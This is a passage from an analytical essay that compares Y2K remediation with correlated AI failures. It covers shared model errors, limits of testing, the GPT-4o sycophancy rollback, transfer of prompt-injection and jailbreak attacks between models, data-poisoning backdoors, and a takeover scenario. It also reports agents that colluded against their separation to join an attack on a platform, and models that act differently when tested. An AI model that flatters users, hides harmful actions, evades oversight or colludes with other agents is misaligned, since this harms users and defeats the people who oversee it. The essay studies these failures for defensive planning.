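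(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In their data, σ² was 0.021 and the floor, ρσ², was 0.010. Ten such models together have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 for ten independent ones. The ten therefore have about as much variance as two independent models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a lower figure, about 1.4 independent forecasters, for ten agents running the same model.

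The common cause can also be information that the models share. In a simulated market, replacing random traders with AI agents brought prices closer to the true value. But when AI agents did all the trading and all read the same commentary, which overstated the true value by 25% to 30%, prices strayed five to seven times as far from it as they did with random traders alone. The simulation had one asset and simplified trading rules, so the size of the effect in a real market is unknown.

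### Programs written separately

Software engineers encountered this problem long before AI. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same program, which used radar readings to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later work traced most of the joint failures to a few mistakes, mainly in geometry.

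*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with AI. Five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the same 200 entry tests that Knight and Leveson set. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

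The researchers traced this fault to a geometric mistake. Several programs had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than necessary. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. The same error appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages, though none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests failed on any input.

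An individual shared error can be as simple as a two-digit year. Once someone has described it, a reviewer can look for it in every program. But finding this one took a million tests and a trusted program to supply the right answers. The error also reveals little about the models, since human programmers had trouble with the same geometry in 1986.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 12 models and 224 contest problems. Their baseline was the overlap expected if programs failed independently. If one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, that overlap is 4 × 5 ÷ 20 = 1 test on average. About 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than this baseline, and the overlap grew on extreme inputs such as the largest permitted values. Voting among five programs gave 44%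 of the improvement that independence would have given, and only 24% when one model had written all five.

Different failures could also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake of relying on overall totals, such as the size of a grid, when the arrangement of its contents mattered.

In their results, stronger models had less in common with other models, whereas Kim, Goel and Ross and their colleagues all found that similarity increased with accuracy or capability. The type of test may explain this difference. In programming, weak models made elementary mistakes that many other models also made. Of the 254 programs that ran out of time because they used a slow method, four models wrote 209 and the strongest models wrote none. In a multiple-choice test, a strong model makes few errors, and these probably cluster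 on questions with one very tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the official answers would also make strong models appear to fail alike, because they would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. If so, the finding that better models fail more alike is partly a result of using multiple-choice tests, and it may not hold for other kinds of work.

### Looking for a cause inside the models

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping training data, similar training on human preferences, and a shared basic design as possible reasons why models resemble each other, but tests none of them. There is some evidence that training after the initial stage contributes. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes converged more strongly in models trained to follow instructions, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, as its title states, attributes the effect to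 training on preferences. A repairer still would not know where in a model to look, because a language model consists of billions of numbers that were set by training and that nobody has labelled, whereas a COBOL program had names and lengths for its fields.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its answers, would be the closest thing to a code scanner. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary of internal features, meaning patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, built for four language models. Of the 90 features examined, 88 represented the same concept in all four models. Strengthening a feature for rock layers made one model more likely to produce words such as "sedimentary" and another more likely to produce the Chinese equivalents. Models from different makers therefore do have parts in common, but these are ordinary concepts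 that a model needs, and sharing them does not mean the models make the same mistakes.

Methods that explain a model's correct answers also tend to do badly on its wrong ones. A circuit is a small part of a model that researchers propose as the mechanism for some behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that most of the circuits tested did not adequately account for the model's errors, and often reproduced only its correct behaviour. A circuit might give the right answer where the whole model gives a wrong one, in which case the cause of the error must lie outside the circuit.

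Knowing what a model represents may not be enough to correct it, either. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four methods on 400 medical cases that doctors had assessed, focusing on patients whom two models had wrongly classed as not urgent. The models encoded the relevant information almost perfectly, but the methods could not correct the errors. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that few have led to better performance. As of November 2026, nobody could search a model for the errors it shares with others, though this could change quickly.

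### Which AI failures have a known cause

Shared-model failure comes closest to Y2K. When a provider's servers fail or an update breaks a service, engineers can usually trace the problem to something they changed and undo it. But they learn the cause only after the failure, and customers may never learn it. If an update has altered the model's judgement, the provider can return to the old version without finding out what went wrong in the new one.

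Shared error has no general explanation. People can measure it and can sometimes describe one instance exactly, as with the circles, but they cannot list the shared mistakes in today's models that no one has yet seen.

The causes of shared vulnerability are partly known. Ghanem lists ways models can come to share a weakness, including common training data, descent from the same earlier model and identical surrounding tools, and suggests a test for each. The tools are the easiest to check because they are ordinary software. The code that models write is also ordinary software, and Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% had a security flaw and the models made broadly the same errors. Scanners can look for such flaws because programmers have a list of named ones, but no such list exists for weaknesses in the models themselves.

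In a cascade, the connections between agents are easier to understand than the first mistake. A company can record which agents send information to which others, much as large firms checked their links with suppliers before 2000. But Reid and colleagues point out that agents do not follow a set plan, which makes them harder to predict. A map of the permitted connections will show where an error could travel, but not which path it will take.

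## Repairs that could be tested

Owners who understood the date fault could test, long before 2000, whether a repair had removed it. They usually did this by setting the computer's clock to the last minutes of 1999 and watching what happened. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut its assembly plant at Sterling Heights, Michigan, and turned the plant's clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system failed, and nobody could get in or out. The time clocks failed too, so the company could not have paid its workers. "We got a lot of surprises," said Robert Eaton, Chrysler's chairman, as quoted by Thomas.

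In mid-1998, a nuclear utility in Sweden also set the clocks in its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000. Its officials expected nothing unusual, but the computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Engineers at the Millennium Dome in London moved its clock to 23.55 on 31 December 1999, and when it reached midnight, so many errors appeared that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them. The engineers had to correct them all before the real midnight, when the Dome had a reception for VIPs.

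### Why one test could be enough

Testers need to know what counts as a pass, and the four British rules of 1997 defined this in only a few lines of BSI's *British Standards Institution Definitions*. A reactor that shuts down on 1 January 2000 breaks the rule that no date may interrupt operation. The few faulty controllers that Kraft found among its 832 had errors in a subtraction routine, which broke the rule that date functions must work consistently. Some also mishandled the leap day, which broke another rule. Kraft tested every controller because, if it did not know whether a machine had cooked food properly, it would have had to stop the line and destroy the food.

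The rules left some room for argument. In June 1998 an MP asked why they were deficient for real-time systems. According to Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament, a trade minister replied that the document was not a standard in the strict sense, and that BSI was reviewing it after the telecommunications industry raised questions about its interpretation. Suppliers could still state whether they met each rule, as the maker of the software package FlagShip did by writing "fully conformant" under each one.

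Testers could also create the dangerous condition at any time by moving a computer's clock forward, though they had to do this in more than one way. Many personal computers showed the fault only after a restart, so a tester who only watched the clock pass midnight would have missed it. The leap day needed its own test. Moving the clock on a working system could corrupt its records, so careful owners tested a separate copy.

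Finally, ordinary software behaved the same way in a test as in use. Given the date 1 January 2000, a payroll program did the same subtraction and got the same answer whether the date was real or typed in by a tester, so one run was enough to check that calculation. If the tester ran the program again with the same date after the repair, any change in the result had to come from the repair.

### Faults that got past the tests

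Many owners relied on their suppliers' word instead of testing for themselves. In a statement quoted by the National Academies, QLogic, a maker of computer components, warned that its products would not be compliant if any other part of the customer's computer was not. Other suppliers wrote similar warnings. Each could vouch for its own part, but the Air Force needed to know whether the whole system would work. Suppliers also had a reason to declare their older products noncompliant, because customers would then buy new ones. Thomas says some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

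During a two-day test at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi, the Air Force found that systems listed as compliant, including off-the-shelf commercial software, malfunctioned when the date changed. On a CD of Y2K guidance, Microsoft advised customers to test their entire infrastructure because checking applications alone was too narrow.

Connections between systems caused trouble at the rollover. At 4 a.m. on 1 January, the systems that report visibility on British runways made a routine check with a master computer and shut down because their date did not match. The air traffic service had a large Y2K programme, which Thomas audited. The weather was fine and nobody was flying, so the failure did no harm. In the United States, GAO reported that Medicare contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Most came from doctors, hospitals and other providers that had not upgraded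 their own systems, so testing Medicare's computers could not have corrected them.

Some repairs were faulty. The Pentagon incorrectly repaired the ground station that processed its satellite data. According to Thomas, the next repair left very little data coming from five satellites for several days, while GAO cites the Defense Department's report that the system was fully working again on 3 January. Another mistaken precaution disabled a Pentagon website, and a last-second fix to a different system delayed flights along the whole East Coast. A repair is new software, so it needs the same test as the program it replaces. Windowing, the cheap method of guessing the century, was especially easy to get wrong because programmers had to change many small pieces of code and could overlook one.

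The system that produced the wrong Down's syndrome results in British hospitals had worked perfectly for ten years. After the rollover it kept producing risk figures, so no breakdown alerted anyone. A tester who moved the clock forward and saw that the system stayed up might well have passed it. Catching the fault required calculating a few women's risks separately and comparing the answers.

An engineer could probably have reproduced any of these faults in advance by connecting the right machines, setting their clocks forward and checking the results. People missed the faults because their tests were incomplete. By contrast, even very thorough tests of an AI model leave some doubt.

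### How many clean answers are enough

A company whose AI model has gone wrong can retrain it, put a filter around it, return to an earlier version or switch to another provider's model. Retraining is the hardest of these to test because it changes many of the model's internal numbers at once, and nobody has a list of the questions that might now produce a bad answer. Testers can only ask many questions and count the failures.

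If the retrained model fails on a proportion p of questions, the chance that it answers n independent questions without failing is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls below 5% when n is at least about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a tester asks n independent questions and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

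*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the number of clean trials for failure rates down to one in 100,000, and the table's last row extends that calculation. The right-hand column multiplies the failure rate by the number of questions, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean answers needed | Failures a day at that rate, with a million questions a day |
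|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 1 |

Common failures are easy to rule out. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on 1% of such requests would pass all 520 by luck only one time in 200. A model that fails on one in 1,000 would pass them all 59% of the time, so a clean result would mean very little. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed had 2,100 questions. Three million questions would not be many for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but people or software would also have to judge the answers.

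The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but they often are not, because test writers tend to produce families of similar prompts. If the prompts come in families of ten, and the results within each family have a correlation of only 0.1, then by Kaur's formula 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested models repeatedly on the same prompts. The measured failure rate was close to zero with only a few answers per prompt, and it settled at a higher figure as the answers accumulated. Failures continued at about 5.5% even with the randomness setting at zero.

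More seriously, a clean result applies only to questions like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 questions from real users, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. Requests from people trying to cause harm might look more like the test prompts, but Kaur had no collection of such requests to check. If a model fails mainly on questions that the test leaves out, no number of clean answers will reveal the problem. Y2K testers avoided this problem because they knew which dates to try.

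Language models can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, as Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.

Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer trials. Suppose a team that sets out to break a model would succeed against 90% of the models with a certain fault and 10% of those without it. If the team fails, the odds that the model has the fault drop to a ninth of what they were (0.1 ÷ 0.9). By Kaur's calculation, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 questions to provide as much evidence about a fault that shows up once in 1,000 answers. The team must first show that it succeeds 90% of the time, and for that it needs a model that is known to have the fault. After a repair, the company can use the unrepaired version, so it can have one team attack both versions without telling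 the team which is which. This is the nearest thing to running a payroll program on the same date before and after its repair, although it won't find new faults that the retraining introduced.

### Very rare failures

Engineers had reached the limits of this kind of testing before AI. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a program would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

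People usually test software, repair each fault as it appears, and watch the failure rate fall. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this approach on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 repairs to become reliable enough, and at ten inputs a second the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years to find. Repairing a program or retraining a model also produces a new version, so a long run of clean results from the old version counts only if one assumes that the change did no damage.

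Their argument about backup programs bears most directly on correlated failure. Suppose three programs do the same job, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test the system for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs fail independently and expect about three joint failures in 10 billion hours, when the true rate would be more than 300 times as high. Testing therefore cannot establish that joint failures are extremely rare, though it can reveal frequent ones.

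This view has become fairly standard. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way. Most uses of AI don't need a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion. But a hospital that uses several models to check each other is relying on joint failures being rare, and it can't measure how rare they are.

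### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version had passed its tests, but it was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT gave some that celebrated hunger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI post reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

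According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model generally did well on the company's standard question sets before the release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

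OpenAI already had a written definition of good behaviour, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the company lacked a test that applied the definition. The user trial may have favoured more flattering models, because it judged the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The update had also trained the model partly on these ratings.

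The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. At Keesler, too, components that had each passed went wrong when they ran together. OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but with tests that did not check for sycophancy.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when other measurements looked good. This should make the same failure easier to catch, though the company acknowledged that its tests will not catch everything.

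### Filters, earlier versions and other providers

A filter checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. If the filter is ordinary software, such as a rule that blocks any payment above $10,000, testers can check it the way Y2K testers checked date calculations, by trying $9,999, $10,000 and $10,001. They can be certain that the rule works as written, but they still have to sample cases to find out whether it prevents the harm they are worried about.

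Many filters are AI models, and these may miss the same flaws as the model they check. To measure this, Ghanem proposes planting known flaws from another source and comparing how often the filter misses them with how often it misses the model's own flaws. If a filter misses 10% of the planted flaws and 40% of the model's own, the ratio is 4, and a test that used only planted flaws would understate its miss rate on the model's own flaws by a factor of four. Small changes in wording can also affect a model's verdict. In research that Ghanem cites, renaming parts of a program changed GPT-4's verdict on its security in about one case in six. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent.

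Returning to an earlier version is easier to check. Engineers can confirm that they have restored the same files, and they have a record of how that version behaved with real users, which is far larger than any test set. But a rollback also restores any faults the earlier version had. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, so rolling back removed the sudden increase but left whatever sycophancy was there before. A rollback also cannot fix a fault that every earlier version shares.

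A customer who switches to another provider can test the new model on a few thousand saved questions before relying on it. If the model gets all of 3,000 independent cases right, its failure rate on similar cases is probably below one in 1,000. The customer has to know the right answers to run this test. It is easier to compare the new model's answers with the old model's, but models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, and a shared mistake would count as a pass.

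### Rehearsing the loss of a provider

An outage at an AI provider can be rehearsed almost as exactly as the rollover. A hospital or bank can cut its own connection to the provider at a quiet time and check whether its software detects the loss, whether the backup takes over, how long that takes, and whether staff can do the work without the AI. It can do this without the provider's permission and without knowing what might cause a real outage, because a server that stops responding looks much the same to the customer whether the cause is a fire, a faulty update or an attack.

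Y2K planners learned to do this as well as repair their systems. After the Keesler test, Air Force staff were advised to review their plans for working without computers and to test their workarounds thoroughly. According to the National Academies, staff rarely reviewed these plans, some bases could not find theirs, and most plans amounted to going back to pen and paper. Good backups limited the damage when repairs failed. The Pentagon used backup procedures to meet its most urgent intelligence needs while the ground station was down. When Louisiana's system for checking Medicaid eligibility rejected 29 February 2000 as a date and stopped for about ten hours, other ways of checking were available, and the state reported that no patient should have been refused care.

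One customer's rehearsal can't show what would happen if all of a provider's customers lost it at once. Thousands of companies might turn to the same two or three alternatives within minutes, and those might not have the capacity. Large customers and providers could rehearse that together, but it would be expensive, and the providers would have to agree. A rehearsal also covers only a provider that stops answering. If the model keeps answering but gets worse, as GPT-4o did, the backup may never start.

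### What a test could settle for each kind of failure

Shared-model failure is the closest to Y2K because customers can rehearse an outage exactly and a provider can check that it has restored an earlier version. But providers test an update only on a sample of cases before release, and OpenAI found that a bad update can pass and reach everyone within two days.

Testers can measure shared error well when it is common. Suppose that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and a repair is meant to reduce that to 40%. Testing them on about a hundred questions that both get wrong, before the repair and again after it, should usually be enough to detect the change. Testers can also check for a specific mistake once someone has described it. The three points that misled the coding agents in the last section would make a permanent test for any program that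 draws circles round points. Neither method works for rare shared mistakes that nobody has described, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave.

For a shared vulnerability, a developer can repeat a known attack to confirm that it no longer works, and several developers can do the same on all their models. Passing this test gives little evidence about slightly different attacks. It also can't be used to estimate the risk numerically, because the rule of three assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people ask in use.

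Cascades can be partly tested. A company can enter a wrong job title in a copy of its office system and watch how far the error spreads. If 300 independent attempts all stop before payroll, the chance of such an error getting through is probably below 1%. Fixed limits on what each agent may do are easier to test because testers can check them exactly. A cascade across several companies is harder to test because no single company controls all the systems. In 1999, even the owners who checked their own machines most carefully could be affected by faults in someone else's.

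## A fault with no opponent behind it

A payroll program that passed its date tests in 1998 was still sound at the rollover, as long as nobody had changed it. No adversary was searching for machines that inspectors had missed, or waiting for the consultants to leave before causing another failure. Each finished repair left less work to do, so OMB could measure progress by counting ready systems.

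Owners and suppliers could also warn each other in public. *Y2K*, the LessWrong post about Thomas's lecture, quotes his account of how the building company Bovis wrote to the owners of 870 buildings in June 1998 to warn that their heating, ventilation and intruder alarms might fail. A burglar who read the letter would learn when an alarm might fail but could not make it fail sooner, and the owner had eighteen months to replace it. Britain's Ministry of Defence admitted that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire back at an attacker. A hostile air force could have used that fact only if the ministry had left the fault in place until 2000.

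### Intentional and systemic risk

The National Academies study of the Air Force's Y2K work distinguishes two sources of risk to computer systems. Intentional risk comes from an enemy who tries to disrupt them, while systemic risk comes from their complexity, their dependence on each other, and how people manage them. Y2K was a systemic risk. In 1997 a presidential commission had described a threat as a capability linked to "hostile intent". By that definition Y2K was not a threat, because it came from a shortcut programmers took to save memory, although the Air Force worked on it for nearly five years.

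The general aim against an enemy is deterrence, but people facing a systemic fault depend on each other, so they gain by talking and coordinating. According to the study, it is also clearer who has to respond to an enemy than to a systemic fault, which can lie between two offices, neither of which is responsible for it.

An opponent also makes it riskier to run the same software everywhere. Air Force staff who installed new programs complained that the servers varied too much for them to distribute software sensibly. Their colleagues in information warfare wanted the variety because, as one of them said, if all the software is standardised, "one hole gets you in everywhere". For the date fault, standardisation was an advantage, since a repair that worked on one copy of a program worked on every copy.

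The same office saw a problem with the Air Force's inventory of its systems. Y2K staff needed the list to know what to repair and to avoid checking the same product twice. But it was also "your adversaries' targeting database", so there was a case for classifying it. Sharing the list would not make the date fault any worse, but an attacker could use it, even after 2000.

### Attackers around the rollover

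Y2K attracted opponents, although they had not caused the fault. In October 1999 the CERT Coordination Center, an American group that handled computer security incidents, led a workshop assessment of the threat that produced *Cyber Infrastructure and Malicious Expectations during the Y2K Transition Period* (1999). The assessors expected more attacks around the rollover, partly because the publicity would appeal to people who wanted attention. They thought the many systems that repair teams had altered gave attackers an opening. They also warned that staff might mistake a break-in or billing fraud for a Y2K error. But they expected familiar kinds of attack, and no disruption on a regional or national scale.

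Dorobek's *Year 2000 raises threat of system attacks* reported similar worries from a security forum in Washington. One virus, 2001fix, was disguised as a program that would make a computer ready for 2000. When someone ran it, it sent a malicious program to other people and began deleting files from the user's hard drive. The experts also feared that some of the people hired to repair systems had inserted malicious code or accidentally opened security holes.

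These attackers could use the repair effort as cover or to get into systems, but they could not make a correctly repaired payroll program miscalculate an age again. The danger came from the repairers' access, because one dishonest contractor who worked on hundreds of systems could have caused failures in all of them.

### AI failures without an opponent

Many AI failures have no opponent either. OpenAI's own retraining made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, and models from several companies sometimes choose the same wrong answer without anyone arranging it. Reid and colleagues limit their analysis to failures of this sort, in organisations that control all their own agents. They judged in 2025 that most of the risk to organisations came from what models could not do reliably, rather than from strategic deception. They describe conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors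 instead of checking them. If three agents approved an invoice in this way, the company would wrongly believe it had three independent opinions.

People can share what they learn from such failures, as they did before 2000. After OpenAI published its account of the sycophantic update, any other developer could test for the same fault, and the account did not help anyone cause it.

Repairs to an AI model may not last as long as Y2K repairs did, because a company that retrains or replaces its model every few months can bring an old fault back by accident. Users of the model depend on a provider that keeps changing it, whereas the owners of repaired payroll programs mostly had to avoid breaking them again.

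### Attacks that carry over between models

An attacker who finds a weakness in one model will want to know whether the same attack works on others. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, defines agent hijacking as hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI agent may read, such as an email, a website or a code repository.

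The largest test of hijacking was a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, which their makers have since replaced. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent did the harmful thing and then hid it in its reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

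Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 139 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^139 ≈ 0.5). In the contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. However, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack.

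The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models.

| Model the attacks first worked on | How often they worked on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest to attack | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| Qwen3 VL, one of the easier ones | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that beats the strongest model therefore tends to beat the rest, while one that beats a weak model often fails on stronger ones. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) likewise reports that attacks successful against GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average. An attacker can develop attacks on the most robust model available and expect most of them to work on others. This comes close to the Air Force officer's one hole, even though competing companies make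 the models.

The contest's figures probably overstate the effect somewhat. Only 44 of the rerun attacks came from Opus 4.5, and participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model to another before the rerun. Still, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, which is hard to explain unless the models share some weakness.

Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of correlated failure. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this on 150 small models. They started with 75 models that other researchers had trained, three on each of 25 data mixtures. The three models in each set differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. They gave each of the 75 models the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples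 in a different order each time, and recorded how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts got past each resulting model.

Two models from the same original training run were vulnerable to almost exactly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for separate runs on different data, so repeating the training lowered it much more than changing the data did.

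A new run often changed which attack worked best. The most successful of 91 attack templates remained the best in only 27% of pairs of models from separate runs, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run. But this would give little protection against an attacker with several good attacks, because the 10% of prompts that most often got past one model got past a model trained on different data 92% as often. These models had at most a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and in the main comparison they all had the same safety training, so commercial models may differ from each other more.

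### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant a weakness before a model exists by poisoning its training data, which means getting malicious documents into it. Developers collect much of this data from the public web, where anyone can put up a page. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they learn from more data.

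Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption and found it wrong. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and otherwise behaved normally. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

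Gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, and leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But when the researchers poisoned a later stage of training so that a trigger would make a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned documents again mattered far more than their share of the data.

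If several developers collect the same web pages, the same few hundred poisoned documents could enter all their training data, creating a common cause of failure that someone had planted on purpose. Souly and colleagues did not test this, since they trained the models themselves on data they controlled. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a backdoor, because the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears. Testers before 2000 knew which date to enter, but only the attacker knows the trigger and decides when to use it.

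### When the AI systems are the opponent

Paul Christiano, who warned in November 2026 of an AI takeover within three years, described one way it might happen in his March 2019 post *What failure looks like*. Developers train systems by trying many versions and keeping those that score well. A system that acts to increase its own influence would also score well, because doing good work is a way to gain influence. If developers then favour systems that seem nice and straightforward, they may only make seeming nice the best way to gain influence. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems.

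At first, influence-seeking systems would be useful and look harmless. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company took the money and ran. People would deal with these small failures, perhaps so well that they never got a medium-sized warning. Meanwhile, they would come to depend on automation until they could no longer recover if many systems failed at once, which Christiano called a correlated automation failure. Once recovery is impossible, an influence-seeking system may gain more by controlling what remains after a catastrophe than by continuing to behave.

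He expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse. Others would then face conditions unlike any in their training and fail too. Frightened people would add to the failures. Afterwards the influence-seeking systems would remain, and people would probably be unable to remove them.

The systems would fail together because the same change in circumstances reached all of them at about the same time, as the rollover did. But people would not know the date in advance, and the systems might recognise the change before people did.

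Richard Ngo raised the main objection in the comments under *What failure looks like*. He argued that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have a reason to police each other. He pointed out that the world could not easily recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that does not make such a day likely. Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might be a faster or surer way to gain power than working within the rules, especially if the systems expected people to take their influence back. He cited China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. He thought the leaders of rich democracies don't launch coups because they would gain nothing by it.

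Ngo thought the disagreement depended on whether enough systems could coordinate while others opposed them. He expected this to be hard if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Some AI agents have since coordinated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluator METR, found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate during a test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked, and Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

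Other commenters doubted that AI would make an old problem worse. Tobias Baumann noted that people and companies already seek influence and that others can usually keep them in check to some degree. Jan Kulveit suggested that influence-seeking might take extra computation, in which case training that rewards using less computation would tend to remove it. Ngo reread the post about a year later and found it too vague about what the failing systems would be doing and how people would tell a recoverable shock from an unrecoverable one. He lowered his estimate of how likely the scenario was.

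The vagueness is a weakness because a planner cannot prepare for a failure without knowing whether it involves armies, power grids or banks. Baumann's comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the people who keep a corrupt official in check are usually about as capable as the official, while Christiano was worried about systems that could outthink their overseers.

Readers of the LessWrong page *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow"* also argued over whether to call this scenario an accident or enemy action. One side objected that such a system doesn't hate people and that developers would have created it by mistake. The writer who had used the phrase "enemy action" answered that the two descriptions mean much the same thing here. Treating the system as an enemy is more useful for planning a repair, because a system that looks for gaps in its oversight and adapts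 when people close them is an opponent, however it came to exist.

Developers hope to manage such systems with several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another will hold. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that this works only to the extent that the layers' failures are uncorrelated. An AI system trying to get past these layers would look for situations in which they all fail, and might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

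### How an opponent changes the repair

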